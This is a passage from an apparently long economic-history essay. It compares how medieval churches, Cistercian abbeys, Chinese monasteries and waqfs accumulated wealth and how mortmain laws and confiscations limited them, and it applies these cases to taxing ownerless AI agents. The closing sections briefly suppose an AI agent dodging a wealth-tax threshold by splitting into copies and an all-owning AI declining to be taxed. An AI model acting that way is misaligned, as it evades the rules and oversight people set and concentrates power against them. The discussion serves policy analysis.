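| Italy, eleventh century | about a fifth | all churches |
| Northern France, eleventh century | almost 40% | all churches |
| England, 1086 | 26% | bishops and abbots |
| England, fifteenth century | between a fifth and a third | all churches |
| England, 1535 | 5–17% | monasteries only |

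These figures measure different things, but they suggest that the Church's share rose quickly in the early Middle Ages and then levelled off. In England the share was about the same in the fifteenth century as in 1086, even though founders endowed most of the country's monasteries in the two centuries after the Conquest.

Modest reinvestment would have produced a very different result. In the 1530s English land usually sold for twenty times its annual income, a return of 5 per cent. At that price, a church that spent nine-tenths of its income and bought land with the rest would have grown by half a per cent a year. If the English Church had grown that much faster than other landowners from 1086 to 1535, its share would have risen from 26 to about 77 per cent. Either churches saved less than a tenth of their income, or they lost land about as fast as they bought it.

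### Gifts and the ban on selling

Gifts alone could explain the early growth of the Church's land, though nobody knows exactly how much came from gifts and how much from reinvested income. Suppose churches start with no land, never lose any, and receive one-thousandth of everyone else's land each year. After about 400 years they own a third of all the land, without having reinvested any income. That is roughly the time between the conversion of the emperor Constantine and the year 700.

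The surviving documents mostly record gifts. In an earlier article, *Entrusting Western Europe to the Church, 400–750* (2013), Wood estimated that people gave churches and monasteries probably more than 30 per cent of the Frankish kingdom, which covered much of modern France and western Germany. Bertram acquired most of his estates while he was a bishop, many of them from a king he had supported. Rich houses also attracted gifts more easily. Peyton describes small English monasteries that stayed poor because their poverty put off donors.

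If gifts had continued at one-thousandth a year and churches had lost nothing, they would have owned 70 per cent of the land by 1500. They owned less, partly because gifts slowed and, in England, statutes from 1279 onwards restricted such gifts. Churches also lost land, despite the ban on selling it.

Much church land passed to noblemen through leases. A church could let a nobleman use its land for a limited time, often for life, as long as the church remained the legal owner. Hicklin and colleagues point out that without such leases, a large part of Western Europe's land would have been unavailable to anyone outside the Church. But a powerful tenant could be hard to remove. In 1059 Pope Nicholas II announced that a council had decided to excommunicate people who didn't return church property they held unlawfully, and many charters from the following decades record land being returned.

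Kings and nobles also took land outright. A legal rule that an institution can never lose its property offers limited protection when the people enforcing the rule want the property. *Ecclesiastical Wealth in England in 1086* (Ayton and Davis, 1987) cites an estimate that by 1066 the English king and earls held former monastic land worth at least £1,300 a year.

### The Cistercians

The Cistercians are the religious order most likely to have grown by reinvesting its income. Monks founded the order in Burgundy in 1098 because they thought other monasteries had strayed from the simple life St Benedict prescribed in the sixth century. Its early statutes required the monks to live by their own labour, growing crops and keeping flocks. The statutes barred them from accepting tithes (the tenth of the harvest that farmers owed the Church) or living off dependent peasants.

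*Pre-Reformation Roots of the Protestant Ethic* (Andersen, Bentzen and colleagues, 2015) describes how these rules made the monks rich. Hard work raised their income, and frugality left more of it to invest. Most English villagers farmed scattered strips, but the Cistercians assembled compact estates called granges, which they managed directly. Lay brothers did much of the work. They were typically illiterate peasants who took vows but followed a less demanding routine than the monks. They worked for their keep and had no families to support. The monks also used water power to crush wheat, make cloth and tan leather.

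According to *Redressing the Balance*, the founder of Boxley Abbey in Kent went home to Flanders and left it with only a moderate amount of land. The early abbots added to this piece by piece through grants, purchases and exchanges, and by the beginning of the fourteenth century the abbey had nine granges. Around 1190 the order's governing assembly, the General Chapter, tried to stop abbeys from buying more land, partly because the monks were getting a reputation for greed, but the ban didn't last.

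The Cistercians may also have earned a better return than their neighbours. Donkin (1958), in *Cistercian Sheep, Farming and Wool-Sales in the Thirteenth Century*, found that the monks got more for their wool than most other English producers, partly because they often prepared it more carefully. Their growth therefore came from some combination of gifts, saving and good farming, so we can't use it to measure what saving alone achieved.

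The German sociologist Max Weber saw this as a paradox that had troubled monks in every age: "rational asceticism itself has created the very wealth it rejected". He is better known for arguing that Protestantism encouraged capitalism by teaching ordinary people to work hard and live frugally, and he saw monks as forerunners of those Protestants. Silber (1993), in *Monasticism and the 'Protestant Ethic'*, warns that focusing on this resemblance distorts our picture of how monasteries worked. For example, Calvinist merchants had nothing like the gifts that monasteries received for their prayers.

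Andersen and colleagues tested whether the Cistercians had a lasting effect on the places where they lived. They compared the Cistercian share of religious houses in each English county with the county's population growth from 1377 to 1801. They treated population growth as a sign of rising productivity, assuming that before the late nineteenth century people who produced more also had more surviving children. Counties with a larger Cistercian share were less densely populated than average in 1377, but they grew faster and were more densely populated than average by 1801. The relationship remained after the researchers allowed for soil, coal, rivers and Roman roads.

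Their explanation is that some local people copied the monks' habits and passed them on to their children. If 1 per cent of families work 20 per cent harder than the rest and therefore have 20 per cent more children, they make up about half the population after 25 generations, or roughly 500 years. The same arithmetic would let an ownerless agent overtake its rivals, though here a group of people is growing.

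The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Andersen and colleagues can't rule out that the growth came from some other difference between the counties, or from the slow spread of Cistercian technology. They found that Catholics in European regions that once had Cistercian monasteries value hard work more today, but the link with thrift, which matters more for a difference in retention rates, was far weaker. Even if the explanation is right, the growth benefited the monks' neighbours and continued long after the English monasteries had lost everything they owned.

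### Comfort, debt and leasing

The Cistercians gradually gave up the practices that had made them rich. The General Chapter allowed abbeys to lease out land in 1208, according to the Digital Humanities Institute's study of the Cistercian abbeys of Yorkshire. Rievaulx, one of the largest, leased out most of its land from the late thirteenth century. It was in debt and had fewer and fewer lay brothers to farm the land. In the 1160s it had about 140 monks and 500 lay brothers and servants, but by 1381, after the Black Death, only the abbot, 14 monks and 3 lay brothers remained.

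Leasing often made sense because hired workers cost more than lay brothers and needed supervision, while a tenant paid rent whether or not the harvest was good. But if the rent was fixed for decades, the tenant kept whatever the land earned above it. This is the "value leakage" that Millidge expects to transfer wealth from human landlords to AI agents. At the monasteries, wealth moved the other way, from an institution without owners to the people who farmed its land.

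Debt did more sudden damage. Cistercian abbeys often sold their wool to foreign merchants years in advance, which gave them immediate cash but left them owing wool they did not yet have. Bell, Brooks and Dryburgh (2006), in *‘Leger est aprendre mes fort est arendre’*, studied Pipewell Abbey in Northamptonshire between 1280 and 1330. Its abbots kept signing ambitious contracts and took on new debts to pay old ones, until the abbey was bankrupt and the community dispersed.

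*Cistercian Financial Organisation, 1335–1392* (1973) recounts that in 1338 the Cistercian General Chapter said the whole order was heavily in debt, both at the papal court and at the trade fairs of Champagne, and that its income didn't cover its obligations. The order was famous for its frugality, but in less than 250 years it had gone from buying its neighbours' land to borrowing money.

Older orders had gone through something similar. Møller's *The cycle of monasticism* describes a repeated pattern in which monks set out to live like the first Christians, slid into comfortable living, and provoked reformers to start again. The Cistercians began as one of these reform movements. Each generation of monks had to accept the founders' austerity for itself, and recruits who joined a rich abbey had less reason to do so than those who had joined a poor one.

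An AI agent wouldn't start spending on luxuries like wine, and it could copy its goal exactly into each new version of itself, but neither would protect it from debt. Pipewell's abbots borrowed against future wool because they thought having cash immediately was worth more, and an agent short of money for computing power could make the same mistake.

### Chinese monasteries that lent at interest

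Buddhist monasteries in China reinvested more directly. Monastic rules allowed a community to lend out the goods it received and use the interest for religious purposes. The Chinese called such a fund an "inexhaustible treasury" because it would last for ever if the monks never spent the original gift. The French historian Jacques Gernet described these funds in *Buddhism in Chinese Society*, first published in 1956.

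The most famous treasury was at the Huadu monastery in the capital, Chang'an, in the seventh century. It belonged to the Three Stages sect, whose followers brought it enormous quantities of cash and silk. The sect used a third of the money to repair monasteries, a third to help the poor, and a third for religious offerings. It also made loans, apparently without written contracts. Emperor Xuanzong closed the treasury in 713, after about a century, and later gave its property to other monasteries.

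Ordinary monasteries charged high interest. At Dunhuang, an oasis town on the Silk Road, they lent grain in the spring and commonly collected it after the harvest with 50% interest. If a monastery had lent out all its grain each year at that rate, and every borrower had repaid, its stock would have grown 58-fold in ten years. No oasis could have borrowed that much grain. Like the freelance agent that was short of clients, the monastery would soon have run out of places to invest at the same return.

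In 845 Emperor Wuzong closed almost all of China's monasteries. His edict reported the destruction of more than 4,600 monasteries and 40,000 smaller shrines. The state made 260,500 monks and nuns return to ordinary life and pay tax, and it seized 150,000 slaves and a vast amount of land. Officials melted down bronze statues and bells to make coins. Wuzong died the next year and his successor let many monasteries reopen, but they had lost much of their wealth. Rulers of northern China had already attacked Buddhist monasteries in 446 and 574, and another closed thousands in 955.

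A confiscation that takes everything ends growth, but partial ones needn't slow it much, even if they are repeated. If each of these four confiscations had taken half of the monasteries' wealth, the effect on growth over the 509 years from first to last would have been the same as spending about half a per cent of their capital every year. That is a tenth of what American foundations now have to pay out.

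### The waqf and its fixed instructions

Religious endowments in the Islamic world held even more land than Christian churches did, but they were less free to reinvest. A *waqf* is property, such as a farm or a row of shops, that its owner has permanently given up so that the income can be used for a particular purpose. The income might pay for a mosque, a school or a public fountain. It could also support the founder's descendants, and Wood notes that a family could keep an interest in property after transferring it permanently.

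The economist Timur Kuran argues that rich people founded these endowments partly to protect their wealth, since rulers who readily confiscated private property hesitated to take something sacred. A founder could become the waqf's paid caretaker and appoint a son as successor. In *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (2001), Kuran reports that waqfs held about half of Algeria's farmland in the mid-nineteenth century, a third of Tunisia's in 1883, and an eighth of Egypt's in the early twentieth century.

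Each waqf had to follow its founder's deed. Suppose a deed from 1550 assigned the rent from ten shops to the upkeep of a fountain. Two centuries later, the fountain might need only half the rent, and an eleventh shop might be an excellent investment. Unless the deed allowed it, the caretaker had no clear right to buy the shop, merge the endowment with another, or spend the extra money on a school. Judges sometimes permitted changes, and caretakers sometimes made them without permission, but Kuran concludes that the system kept resources in uses that founders had chosen centuries earlier.

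The waqfs therefore came to hold so much land mainly because people founded new ones, much as gifts explain the Church's early wealth. An ownerless agent whose maker had told it exactly how to spend its income would be in the same position as a waqf's caretaker. It would grow slowly even though it had no heirs or shareholders. Only an agent allowed to move its money into whatever earned most would resemble a Cistercian abbey in its first century.

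### How confiscation ended the accumulation

Comfort, debt and rigid rules slowed religious institutions down, but governments took most of what they had accumulated.

| Date | Who confiscated | What they took |
|---|---|---|
| 743 | Carloman, a Frankish ruler | part of the Church's land, for the army |
| 845 | Emperor Wuzong of China | over 4,600 monasteries and their land |
| 1536–40 | Henry VIII of England | more than 800 religious houses, with at least 5% of the country's land |
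| 1789 | the French National Assembly | all Church land, perhaps 6–10% of the country |
| 1829 | the new Greek government | waqf land, about a third of the country |

Most of these governments needed money. In Fordham University's *Capitulary of Lestinnes, 743*, Carloman cites threats of war and attacks on the borders as his reasons for taking Church land. He takes it only "for a time" and leaves the Church as legal owner, with the soldiers as its tenants. The French revolutionaries had inherited a bankrupt state. Henry VIII had spent his father's savings on wars in Europe, and his subjects resented new taxes.

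Henry also had an opportunity that earlier English kings lacked, because his break with the pope had deprived monasteries of their most powerful protector and religious reformers were already calling monastic life a superstition. Parliament first closed only the houses with incomes under £200 a year, supposedly so that their monks could move to better-run ones. The larger houses then surrendered one by one under pressure, with a few abbots executed for resisting, and by 1540 no monasteries remained.

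The confiscation at least doubled the Crown's income. Henry's officials took about £75,000 worth of gold and silver plate, stripped the lead from the roofs and melted church bells into cannon. Henry could have kept the land as a permanent source of income, but the wars of 1542 to 1547 cost about £2 million. By his death in 1547 the Crown had disposed of about two-thirds of the land, and sales had brought in £812,000.

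Some people fought to save the monasteries. In October 1536 thousands of men across northern England joined a rebellion called the Pilgrimage of Grace. Historians have disagreed about whether they were angrier about taxes, religion or the closures, so Peyton compared the parishes where rebels gathered with those where they didn't. Only the amount of land monasteries owned in a parish consistently predicted rebellion. The link was stronger where the land probably had tenants, who might face eviction by a new owner, than where monks farmed it with hired workers.

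Supporting beneficiaries thus slowed the monasteries' growth but also gave people a reason to defend them. An ownerless agent that paid nothing to anyone would have fewer defenders. Its customers might miss its low prices, but they could probably buy the same service from another agent. Confiscating its money, if the government could find it, would also be more popular than closing a monastery that fed the poor.

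The rebellion failed, and most of the land eventually went to the gentry, the class just below the great aristocrats. Peyton traced the Devon buyers' surnames through three centuries of tax records and compared them with surnames that had been equally common, and whose holders had been equally rich, before the sales. People with the buyers' surnames were still noticeably richer in the nineteenth century. These families had heirs to provide for and could spend or sell whatever they liked, yet they kept an advantage from the land for about 300 years.

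## The mortmain laws and what they achieved

Edward I banned monasteries from acquiring more land in 1279, more than 250 years before Henry VIII took the land they had. Edward's Statute of Mortmain is the best known of many laws that restricted gifts and sales of land to institutions that never die. Supporters of these laws mostly feared losing income from particular pieces of land, and fewer worried that the Church's wealth would compound.

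### What a lord lost

Nearly everyone who held land in medieval England held it from a lord. The king granted estates to barons, who granted parts of them to knights, and each tenant owed his lord some service, such as fighting.

Lords also profited from certain events in a tenant's family. When a tenant died, the heir paid a fee called a relief to take over the land. If the heir was a child, the lord kept the land's profits, without having to account for them, until a boy reached 21 or a girl 16, according to *Inquisitiones Post Mortem*, an article on the inquiries that followed a landholder's death. The lord could also sell the right to choose whom the heir married. If the tenant committed a felony or died without an heir, the lord got the land back, which lawyers called escheat.

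A monastery never died, had no heirs to marry off and couldn't commit a felony, so a gift of land to one ended all these payments permanently.

Suppose a manor earns £20 a year and passes to a new heir every 25 years, and each heir pays the lord a relief of £5. One heir in four inherits ten years before coming of age, and the lord takes the land's income until then. Over a century, the lord collects £20 in reliefs and £200 from the child's land. That is £2.20 a year, or 11 per cent of the manor's income, without counting marriages and escheats. If the tenant gives the manor to an abbey in return for prayers for the tenant's soul, the lord bears part of the cost by losing this income.

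Townspeople had a similar complaint about taxes, because people who lived on church land usually claimed to be exempt. In 1312 the citizens of London wrote to the king that religious houses and other exempt owners had a third of the city's rents but paid nothing to repair its walls (Gross 1907, *Mortmain in Mediaeval Boroughs*). Everyone else therefore had to pay 50 per cent more than if all property had been charged equally. In 1327 the citizens of Canterbury threatened to demolish a convent's mills and stop anyone from selling it food unless it helped to pay for twelve knights.

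Many towns restricted gifts or sales of land to religious houses long before Edward I did. Gross lists 25 towns in England, Wales and Ireland with such restrictions in their charters. The earliest charter, for Okehampton in Devon, dates from before 1162.

Some people did fear accumulation itself. Dublin's laws, written down in about 1300, banned citizens from leaving land to religious houses and warned that if every citizen did so, the clergy might soon own much of the city. Even there, the objection was that the clergy's land would provide no taxes and no young men to defend the city.

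### The English statutes

The first national restrictions came in the 1217 reissue of Magna Carta, according to *Looking to the Future* (2013), a study of how lay patrons reacted to the controls. One clause banned tenants from giving away so much land that they could no longer perform their services with what was left. Another stopped tenants from giving land to a monastery and immediately taking it back as the monastery's tenants. This trick put the monastery between the tenant and the old lord. If the tenant died and left a child, the monastery would collect the profits instead of the old lord, whose own tenant was now the monastery, which never died.

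In 1258 the barons complained that religious houses were still depriving them of reliefs, marriages and escheats. Some versions of a 1259 law required religious houses to get the lord's consent before acquiring land.

The 1279 statute went much further and banned anyone, "religious or other", from buying, selling, giving or leasing land in a way that brought it into mortmain. The text, translated in Fordham's *Statute of Mortmain, 1279*, justifies the ban on the grounds that such transfers deprived the kingdom of services meant for its defence and lords of their escheats. It doesn't mention how much land the Church owned or how fast its holdings were growing.

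The penalty was forfeiture, and the statute left enforcement to the lords who had lost income. The immediate lord had a year to take the land and keep it. If he did nothing, the next lord up had six months, and so on. If none of them acted, the king would take the land and grant it to a new tenant who would perform military service. A lord who had lost perhaps a tenth of a manor's income could gain the whole manor by enforcing the statute against the abbey that had acquired it.

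In 1290 another statute, *Quia Emptores*, let free tenants sell their land without their lord's permission. The buyer took the seller's place and owed the same services to the same lord, so the seller no longer became a lord between them. The lord lost nothing if the buyer was a person, who would also die and leave heirs, but he would lose income if the buyer was an institution that never died. The statute therefore excluded sales into mortmain.

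Monasteries got round the ban by having friends legally own land and pass them the profits. Some clergy also took fields next to their churches and consecrated them as burial grounds. An act of 1391 dealt with both practices, as Catholic Answers' *Mortmain* (2019) explains. Anyone holding land for the benefit of a religious house had to get a licence within a set time or sell the land for some other use. The act also applied the 1279 ban to guilds and town governments because, like monasteries, they didn't die.

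Friends still held land for monasteries afterwards. *The Augustinian Canons in the Diocese of Worcester* (Nichols, 2009) describes how John Joce granted land to five men in 1456, one of them probably the brother of the prior of Lanthony, a religious house in Gloucester. According to the next entry in the prior's register, the men had to transfer the land to the priory, which would say a daily mass for the Joce family. Nichols found no licence for the transfer. One witness to the grant had recently served as the county's escheator, the royal official responsible for catching such transfers.

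### How a licence worked

In May 1280, six months after the ban, the king began granting licences to acquire land despite the statute.

An applicant asked the Crown for permission, and the Crown ordered a local official to find out who would lose by it. According to The National Archives' *Chancery*, a catalogue of these inquiries, the official had to establish who the land was held from, what services were owed for it and what it was worth a year. The official also checked how much land the donor would have left, because a donor who gave away too much could no longer do their share of public duties. In 1331, for example, a Norwich jury opposed a gift of three house plots to a convent because people living on church land paid no city taxes and couldn't serve on juries. If the king approved, the applicant usually got a licence and sometimes paid a fee, called a fine.

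Lanthony Priory's licence for the manor of Elmore in 1358 is a well-documented example. Several clergymen wanted to give the priory the manor, which was worth £12 a year after expenses, and three of its canons (priests who lived together under a rule, much like monks) were to say a daily mass for them and their families. Since 1328 the priory had held a general licence to acquire land worth up to £10 a year in total, subject to approval of each acquisition. Royal officials decided that Elmore used up the whole allowance and charged a further £20. This was 20 months' income from the manor, or about 8 per cent of the manor's price at the usual rate of twenty years' income.

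By the sixteenth century the usual fine was three years' income, or 15 per cent of the purchase price. In the earlier example, the lost dues were 11 per cent of a manor's income, so this fine would have more than made up for them. But the money went to the Crown even if another lord had lost the dues.

A fine of this size only moderately slows reinvestment. A monastery with £115 to invest could buy £100 of land and pay the other £15 to the Crown, so the fine would take about 13 per cent of everything it reinvested. If land earned 5 per cent a year and the monastery saved its entire income, it would grow at 4.35 per cent a year instead of 5.

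Fines were less predictable in the fourteenth century. St Augustine's Abbey in Bristol paid 50 marks (about £33) for permission to take over the income of one parish church and 10 shillings (half a pound) for another. Officials also valued land inconsistently when they counted it towards a general licence. They once treated land worth 10 shillings a year as using up the rest of Kenilworth Priory's allowance. Jones (1975), in *The Crown, Three Benedictine Houses, and the Statute of Mortmain, 1279–1348*, suggests that the Crown may have done this to correct for landholders who understated their land's value.

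### Whether the Church acquired less land

The historian Sandra Raban, who made the fullest study of these licences, found that the Crown issued few of them in the first twenty years. They became common in the early fourteenth century and peaked in about 1335. The small number of early licences suggests that the law at first reduced the Church's acquisitions, which had been brisk in the 1270s. Crowland Abbey in Lincolnshire, for example, had bought a whole manor in 1271 and many smaller properties in the years around it.

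But the small number of licences doesn't necessarily mean that religious houses acquired little land, because some acquired it illegally. Cirencester Abbey in Gloucestershire acquired more than 130 properties this way, most of them during Edward I's reign. Thorney Abbey in Cambridgeshire evaded the law scores of times. Jones calculates that illegal acquisitions made up a sizeable part, though less than half, of the land Thorney gained between 1279 and 1348. Raban thought such evasion was too small to distort the national picture, but Jones disagreed.

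Nobody can say how much acquisitions fell, because the licence records start in 1280 and there is no earlier series to compare them with. In *The Impact of Mortmain Legislation on the Church* (1982), Raban warns that no two scholars would count the licences in exactly the same way and that the records can reveal only broad trends. Raban adds in the book's *Conclusion* (1982) that it remains doubtful how thoroughly officials enforced the law.

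The accounts of individual houses allow a rough comparison. Ramsey Abbey in Huntingdonshire still invested fairly heavily in land from 1285 to 1348, but less than in the 30 years before. Its regular costs had also risen enormously over the previous century because of taxes, the king's visits and pensions for lay people, so it might have bought less land even without the statute.

Nichols studied the Augustinian houses in and around the diocese of Worcester and concluded that the statute had little effect on their growth. Lanthony acquired property on about twenty occasions between 1290 and 1487. The nine acquisitions with known values brought in £136 a year, compared with its income of roughly £200 in 1205. Most of the £136 came from parish churches, and a religious house also needed a licence to take over their income. St Augustine's in Bristol gained very little after 1279, but it had acquired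 all its major churches by 1184, so its growth had slowed almost a century before the law.

Nichols's evidence is weaker for Cirencester because the estimate of how much land the abbey added assumes that each fine equalled about one year's income from the property. The abbey paid £234 in fines for its illegal acquisitions. If the Crown had charged three years' income, as it later did, these properties would have brought in only £78 a year.

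People were already giving less to monasteries when Edward I made the law. Hundreds of religious houses opened in England between 1100 and 1215, but fewer than ten new houses of monks opened between 1216 and 1350. Raban argues that the statute could at most have sped up a decline that had other causes. As poorer people began to give to religious houses, donations shifted from land to cash and goods, which donors could divide among several institutions.

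Nichols found little sign of this change among the hundred or so licences granted to the Worcester houses, nearly all of which concerned land or churches. But people didn't need a licence to give cash, so most cash gifts wouldn't appear in these records.

The later decline has even more possible causes. Only about ten of the Worcester licences date from after 1400. The Black Death had killed much of the population half a century earlier, and some monasteries had less money to spend. In the early fifteenth century, for example, Durham's monks earned much less from their estates than they had in the late thirteenth.

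General licences are the best evidence that the law's upper limits didn't hold monasteries back. Thorney got permission in 1314 to acquire land worth £20 a year and didn't use up the allowance until 1392. Crowland took 71 years to use up the same amount, and Spalding Priory in Lincolnshire took 79. If these houses had been eager to buy but short of permission, they would have used up their allowances sooner. Evasion may explain part of the delay, especially at Thorney, but weak demand for land or a lack of gifts probably explains more.

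The law therefore probably reduced acquisitions for about two decades and then made them slower and more expensive. As the previous section described, the English Church held about the same share of land in the fifteenth century as in 1086. The statute may have helped keep that share from rising, but it can't explain why the share had stopped rising before 1279.

### A limit on the Church or income for the Crown

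Some historians see the statute mainly as a way for the Crown to raise money. The introduction to *Mortmain Legislation and the English Church* (Raban, 1982) quotes T. F. T. Plucknett's view that property continued to flow to the Church, but "from every gift the king took such toll as he could get". S. A. Standen, in a 1973 thesis that Nichols cites, argued that the Crown had planned from the beginning to sell licences.

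Raban thinks the Crown realised only later that it could raise money from licences. It granted only a handful in the first twenty years, which supports this, since a king who wanted fees would have granted more. The Crown also collected less than it could have, as only 33 of the 781 general licences it granted between 1309 and 1377 carried a fine. According to Catholic Answers, English licences never became a recognised source of royal income, unlike French ones, whose price was sometimes a third of the property's value.

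By the fourteenth century, however, the Crown often seems to have preferred fining offenders to taking their land. In 1313 it fined Cirencester £200 for taking land from 58 people without a licence, but let the abbey keep the land. Forfeiture would have returned the land to mortal tenants with heirs, which was the statute's stated purpose. The Crown did occasionally insist on forfeiture. By 1428 it had seized a manor that Kenilworth had bought without a licence, and was collecting £12 a year from it.

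The king could also use licences to repay favours. In the 1390s Lanthony lent the Crown 100 marks and in return got permission to take over the income of three parishes. They were worth 22 marks a year according to the royal record, but 80 according to a papal one. If the papal figure was right, the parishes would bring in the amount of the loan in 15 months.

These two views are compatible, because a fee that raises money also makes growth more expensive. The Crown could also refuse a licence whenever it wanted. But a government that earns money from exceptions has less reason to refuse them, and a rich institution can afford more of them than a poor one. The two smallest priories that Nichols studied, Dodford and Horsley, have no recorded acquisitions after 1279, although they probably couldn't have afforded much land anyway.

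### Later mortmain laws

Later mortmain laws had different purposes. A 1531 act of Henry VIII set a 20-year limit on new arrangements that used land to pay for perpetual prayers. In 1554 Mary I, who restored Catholicism, suspended for 20 years the laws against giving land to the Church.

Parliament abolished most of the old feudal dues in 1660, but in 1736 it passed a new act restricting gifts of land to charity. The act required donors to follow formalities and to make the gift at least twelve months before they died, so a gift of land by will was void. Its supporters worried that dying people would give away their families' inheritance. People could still leave money to charity, as long as it wasn't for buying land.

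France passed a stricter law in 1749. Religious houses, hospitals and other permanent institutions needed royal permission to acquire land or buildings, and nobody could leave them such property by will. The edict still let them buy government bonds, so it encouraged them to lend their savings to the king.

Most American states never adopted the English statutes, but some wrote their own limits. Mississippi's 1890 constitution banned all bequests to religious institutions. The state had relaxed this ban by 1940, according to Campbell (2024) in *Just when you thought the Mortmain law was dead*. People with certain close relatives could then leave up to a third of their estate to religious, charitable or educational institutions if they made the will at least 90 days before they died. The institution had ten years to sell any land it received, or the land went back to the dead person's estate.

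Campbell says American laws of this kind were meant to keep land on the market and subject to tax, protect dying people from pressure by charities, and stop people who had been stingy all their lives from giving to charity at their families' expense.

Mississippi repealed its mortmain law in the early 1990s, but the law still decided a case in 2023. Harvey McCool, a minister who died in 1969, had left mineral rights to a Baptist foundation, which was to hold them for his wife and sister and, after their deaths, use them to support missionaries. In 2019 the foundation asked a court to confirm that it owned the rights. The state's highest court ruled that the foundation had lost them in 1979, because it could have sold them at any time in the ten years after McCool's death and hadn't. A sale would have let the foundation keep the full value of the gift in cash.

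England abolished its mortmain law in the Charities Act 1960.

### What the laws left alone

Most of these laws restricted only what institutions could acquire. An English abbey that owned 10,000 acres in 1279 could keep all of them and spend the income as it liked. The statute could stop the abbey's share of land from rising but couldn't reduce it.

The mortmain laws also applied mainly to land, which was unusually easy to regulate. An abbey couldn't hide a manor or move it abroad. The neighbours knew who farmed it, and a jury could estimate its yearly value. The manor's lord lost money when an abbey acquired it, and could win the land by reporting the transfer. Even so, Thorney and Cirencester broke the law repeatedly and kept most of what they gained.

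The statute left monasteries free to accumulate money, sheep, wool and silver plate. In principle, an abbey with a £100 surplus could spend all of it on a bigger flock without asking permission. If land returned 4.35 per cent after the licence fee, any investment that earned more was a better choice. Medieval England had few good investments other than land, partly because the Church condemned lending at interest, so a restriction on land mattered far more than it would today.

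Some towns in continental Europe tried to close this gap. Gross mentions laws that limited gifts of movable property to the clergy, and others that banned citizens from entering the Church in case their property went with them. Some towns let the clergy acquire land but made them sell it to a citizen within a year. Others taxed any property that passed out of citizens' ownership, which protected the town's revenue without banning the transfer.

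The citizens of Hereford negotiated a limit instead. In 1262 they agreed that people living on the bishop's land could buy and sell in the city without paying tolls, provided they weren't merchants. In return, the bishop and the cathedral clergy promised to acquire no more of the king's properties in the city. The bishop had reason to accept because his tenants wanted to use the city's market.

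## Limits on accumulation that could be applied to AI agents

The English mortmain laws restricted how much land monasteries could acquire, but left them free to build up flocks and silver. A yearly tax on everything an agent owns would close that gap, and the rate could be quite low. Suppose again that all capital earns 10 per cent a year, people spend 2 per cent of their wealth, and ownerless agents spend nothing. A tax of 1.8 per cent a year on the agents' capital would slow their growth to 8 per cent, the same as people's, and their share of wealth would stop rising.

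The economist Gabriel Zucman has proposed a similar rate for the very rich, a minimum tax of 2 per cent a year on the wealth of people with at least €100 million (Prospect, *Gabriel Zucman*, 2026). An agent could stay under that threshold by dividing its money among copies that each held €99 million. The tax would also have to fall only on ownerless agents, unless people saved the revenue, as Christiano's suggestion of taxing savers requires.

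A one-time tax does much less. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions a bill that would take a one-time, stock-based tax from large AI companies to start a public wealth fund. Ownerless agents have no stock to hand over, but a government could take a fifth of their capital. In the 10 per cent example, this would delay their reaching half of all wealth by about 12 years out of 250.

### The best tax on an AI that owns everything

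Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, worked out the best tax rate for an extreme case in which a single AI entity owns all the capital and decides how to use it. People own nothing and earn no wages, so they live entirely on what the government collects from the AI.

The AI's capital, *K*, produces *A* × *K* each year, where *A* includes the capital that is left after depreciation. The AI spends *d* per unit of capital on its own goals. The government can't tax this spending, and it does people no good. The government takes a share *τ* of everything else, and the AI reinvests what remains:

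*next year's capital* = (1 − *τ*) × (*A* − *d*) × *K*.

The AI maximises the sum of the logarithms of its yearly spending, weighting each year *γ* times as much as the year before. It therefore spends a fraction 1 − *γ* of its output, whatever the tax rate *τ*. A tax makes saving less rewarding, but it also makes the AI poorer in future, which is a reason to save more. With logarithms, these two effects cancel. Capital is multiplied by (1 − *τ*)*γA* every year.

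The government maximises the same kind of sum for people's consumption, with its own yearly weight *β*, the human discount factor. A higher tax gives people a larger share of the AI's resources every year, but those resources grow more slowly. The gain and the loss balance when

(1 − *β*) ÷ *τ* = *β* ÷ (1 − *τ*),

which gives *τ* = 1 − *β*. If people value a benefit next year at 96 per cent of the same benefit today, the best tax is 4 per cent. The AI's productivity and patience don't affect the answer, so the rate would be the same for an agent that spent almost nothing on itself.

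Suppose the AI has 100 units of capital, *A* is 1.25 and *γ* is 0.96. It produces 125 units and spends 5 on its own goals. The government takes 4 per cent of the remaining 120, or 4.8 units, and the AI starts the next year with 115.2. The tax falls on the whole stock of capital as well as the year's return, although Korinek and Lockwood call it a tax on capital income. The 4.8 units are 24 per cent of the 20 units by which the AI's capital would otherwise have grown.

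Their second example assumes that people are less willing to put off consumption. The best rate is then

*τ* = 1 − *β*^σ × (*γA*)^(σ − 1),

where *σ* measures that willingness and equals 1 in the first example. With *σ* at 0.5, *β* at 0.96 and *γA* at 1.2, the rate is about 11 per cent. People expect to be much richer later, when an extra unit will matter less to them, so they take more now. If *γA* were 2, meaning that capital could double every year, the best rate would be about 31 per cent.

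The tax supports people without giving them any capital. In the first example, people's consumption grows by 15.2 per cent a year, although the AI still owns everything.

The same rates would have a different effect on ownerless agents that started with 1 per cent of wealth. If all capital earned 10 per cent a year, a 4 per cent annual tax on only these agents' wealth would cut their growth to 5.6 per cent, and their share would shrink. If capital earned 100 per cent a year and people spent a fifth of their income, the agents would still catch up with people under that tax, but it would take 71 years instead of 44, while a 31 per cent tax would stop them from catching up.

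### Why other taxes miss the money

While people still own the machines, Korinek and Lockwood prefer to tax consumption. People eventually spend what they earn, and a constant consumption tax doesn't discourage them from saving first.

A tax on people's consumption fails when an AI owns the capital, because the AI buys chips and power stations instead of consumer goods. In the model, people's only income comes from the government, so the tax would just take back part of what the government had paid them.

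An ordinary tax on company profits would also miss much of what AI agents earn. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood point out that AI systems running their own companies might reinvest most of their surplus and report little taxable profit. Companies can also deduct interest and the depreciation of their equipment, which roughly exempts the normal return on an investment. A tax meant to limit an AI's accumulation would have to cover everything the AI acquires.

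In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a comment on an earlier draft of their paper, Weinzierl (2025) found taxes on capital less radical than the paper suggests. Most countries already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and corporate profits. Weinzierl argues that these taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate, which may matter more than the investment lost to the taxes. If AI made everyone rich, losing some investment would matter even less.

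That answer assumes that people are still in charge. Weinzierl asks why an AI would let people tax it if they weren't, and doubts that taxation would mean much then. The model doesn't resolve this, because it assumes that the AI always pays its taxes even though it owns the whole economy. This is a strong reason to begin taxing ownerless agents while they are still small. In the 10 per cent example, they would have only 6 per cent of wealth after a century, but if capital doubled every year, governments might have a few decades to act.

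### Compulsory payouts

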